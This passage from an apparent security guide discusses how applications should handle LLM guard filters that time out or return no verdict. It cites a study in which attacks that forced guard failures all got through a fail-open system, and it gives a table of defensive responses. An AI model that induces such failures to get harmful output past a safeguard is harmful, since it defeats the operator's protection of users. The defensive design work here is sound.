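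### When a filter times out

A filter that fails can either let the text through (failing open) or block it (failing closed). The choice matters most when the application calls the filter separately, because the operator's own code then determines which of these happens.

Random filter failures help attackers very little. In the worked example, 60 harmful answers reach the answer filter. If 1% of its checks time out at random, failing open would let through less than one extra harmful answer on average, while failing closed would block nearly 1,000 harmless ones.

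But attackers may be able to cause failures. The language-model guard that Quincozes and colleagues tested returned no usable verdict in 33 of 744 runs, and their system failed open. Their totals imply that all 33 failures happened during attacks and that those attacks all succeeded. None of the 240 harmless runs failed. If attackers could cause a failure every time in the worked example, the answer filter would stop none of the 60.

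The response should therefore depend on what the missing check protects. These suggestions are judgements, and they apply after the application has retried once.

| Failed check | What the application should do |
|---|---|
| Prompt check in a chatbot | Continue only if the answer check is working |
| Answer check in a chatbot | Withhold the answer and offer to try again or contact staff |
| Check on a retrieved document | Answer without the document and tell the user |
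| Check on a tool result | Keep the result away from the model |
| Check before a payment or other lasting action | Stop, and ask a person to review the action |

Besides timing out, a guard built on a language model can refuse to judge, run out of tokens or return a malformed verdict. The application should treat anything other than a clear verdict as a failed check.

Failing closed lets attackers disrupt the service, so the bank should limit the length of messages and the number each customer can send. It should also track failures by customer and check any account with repeated timeouts, such as twenty in an hour, since a single timeout is probably bad luck.
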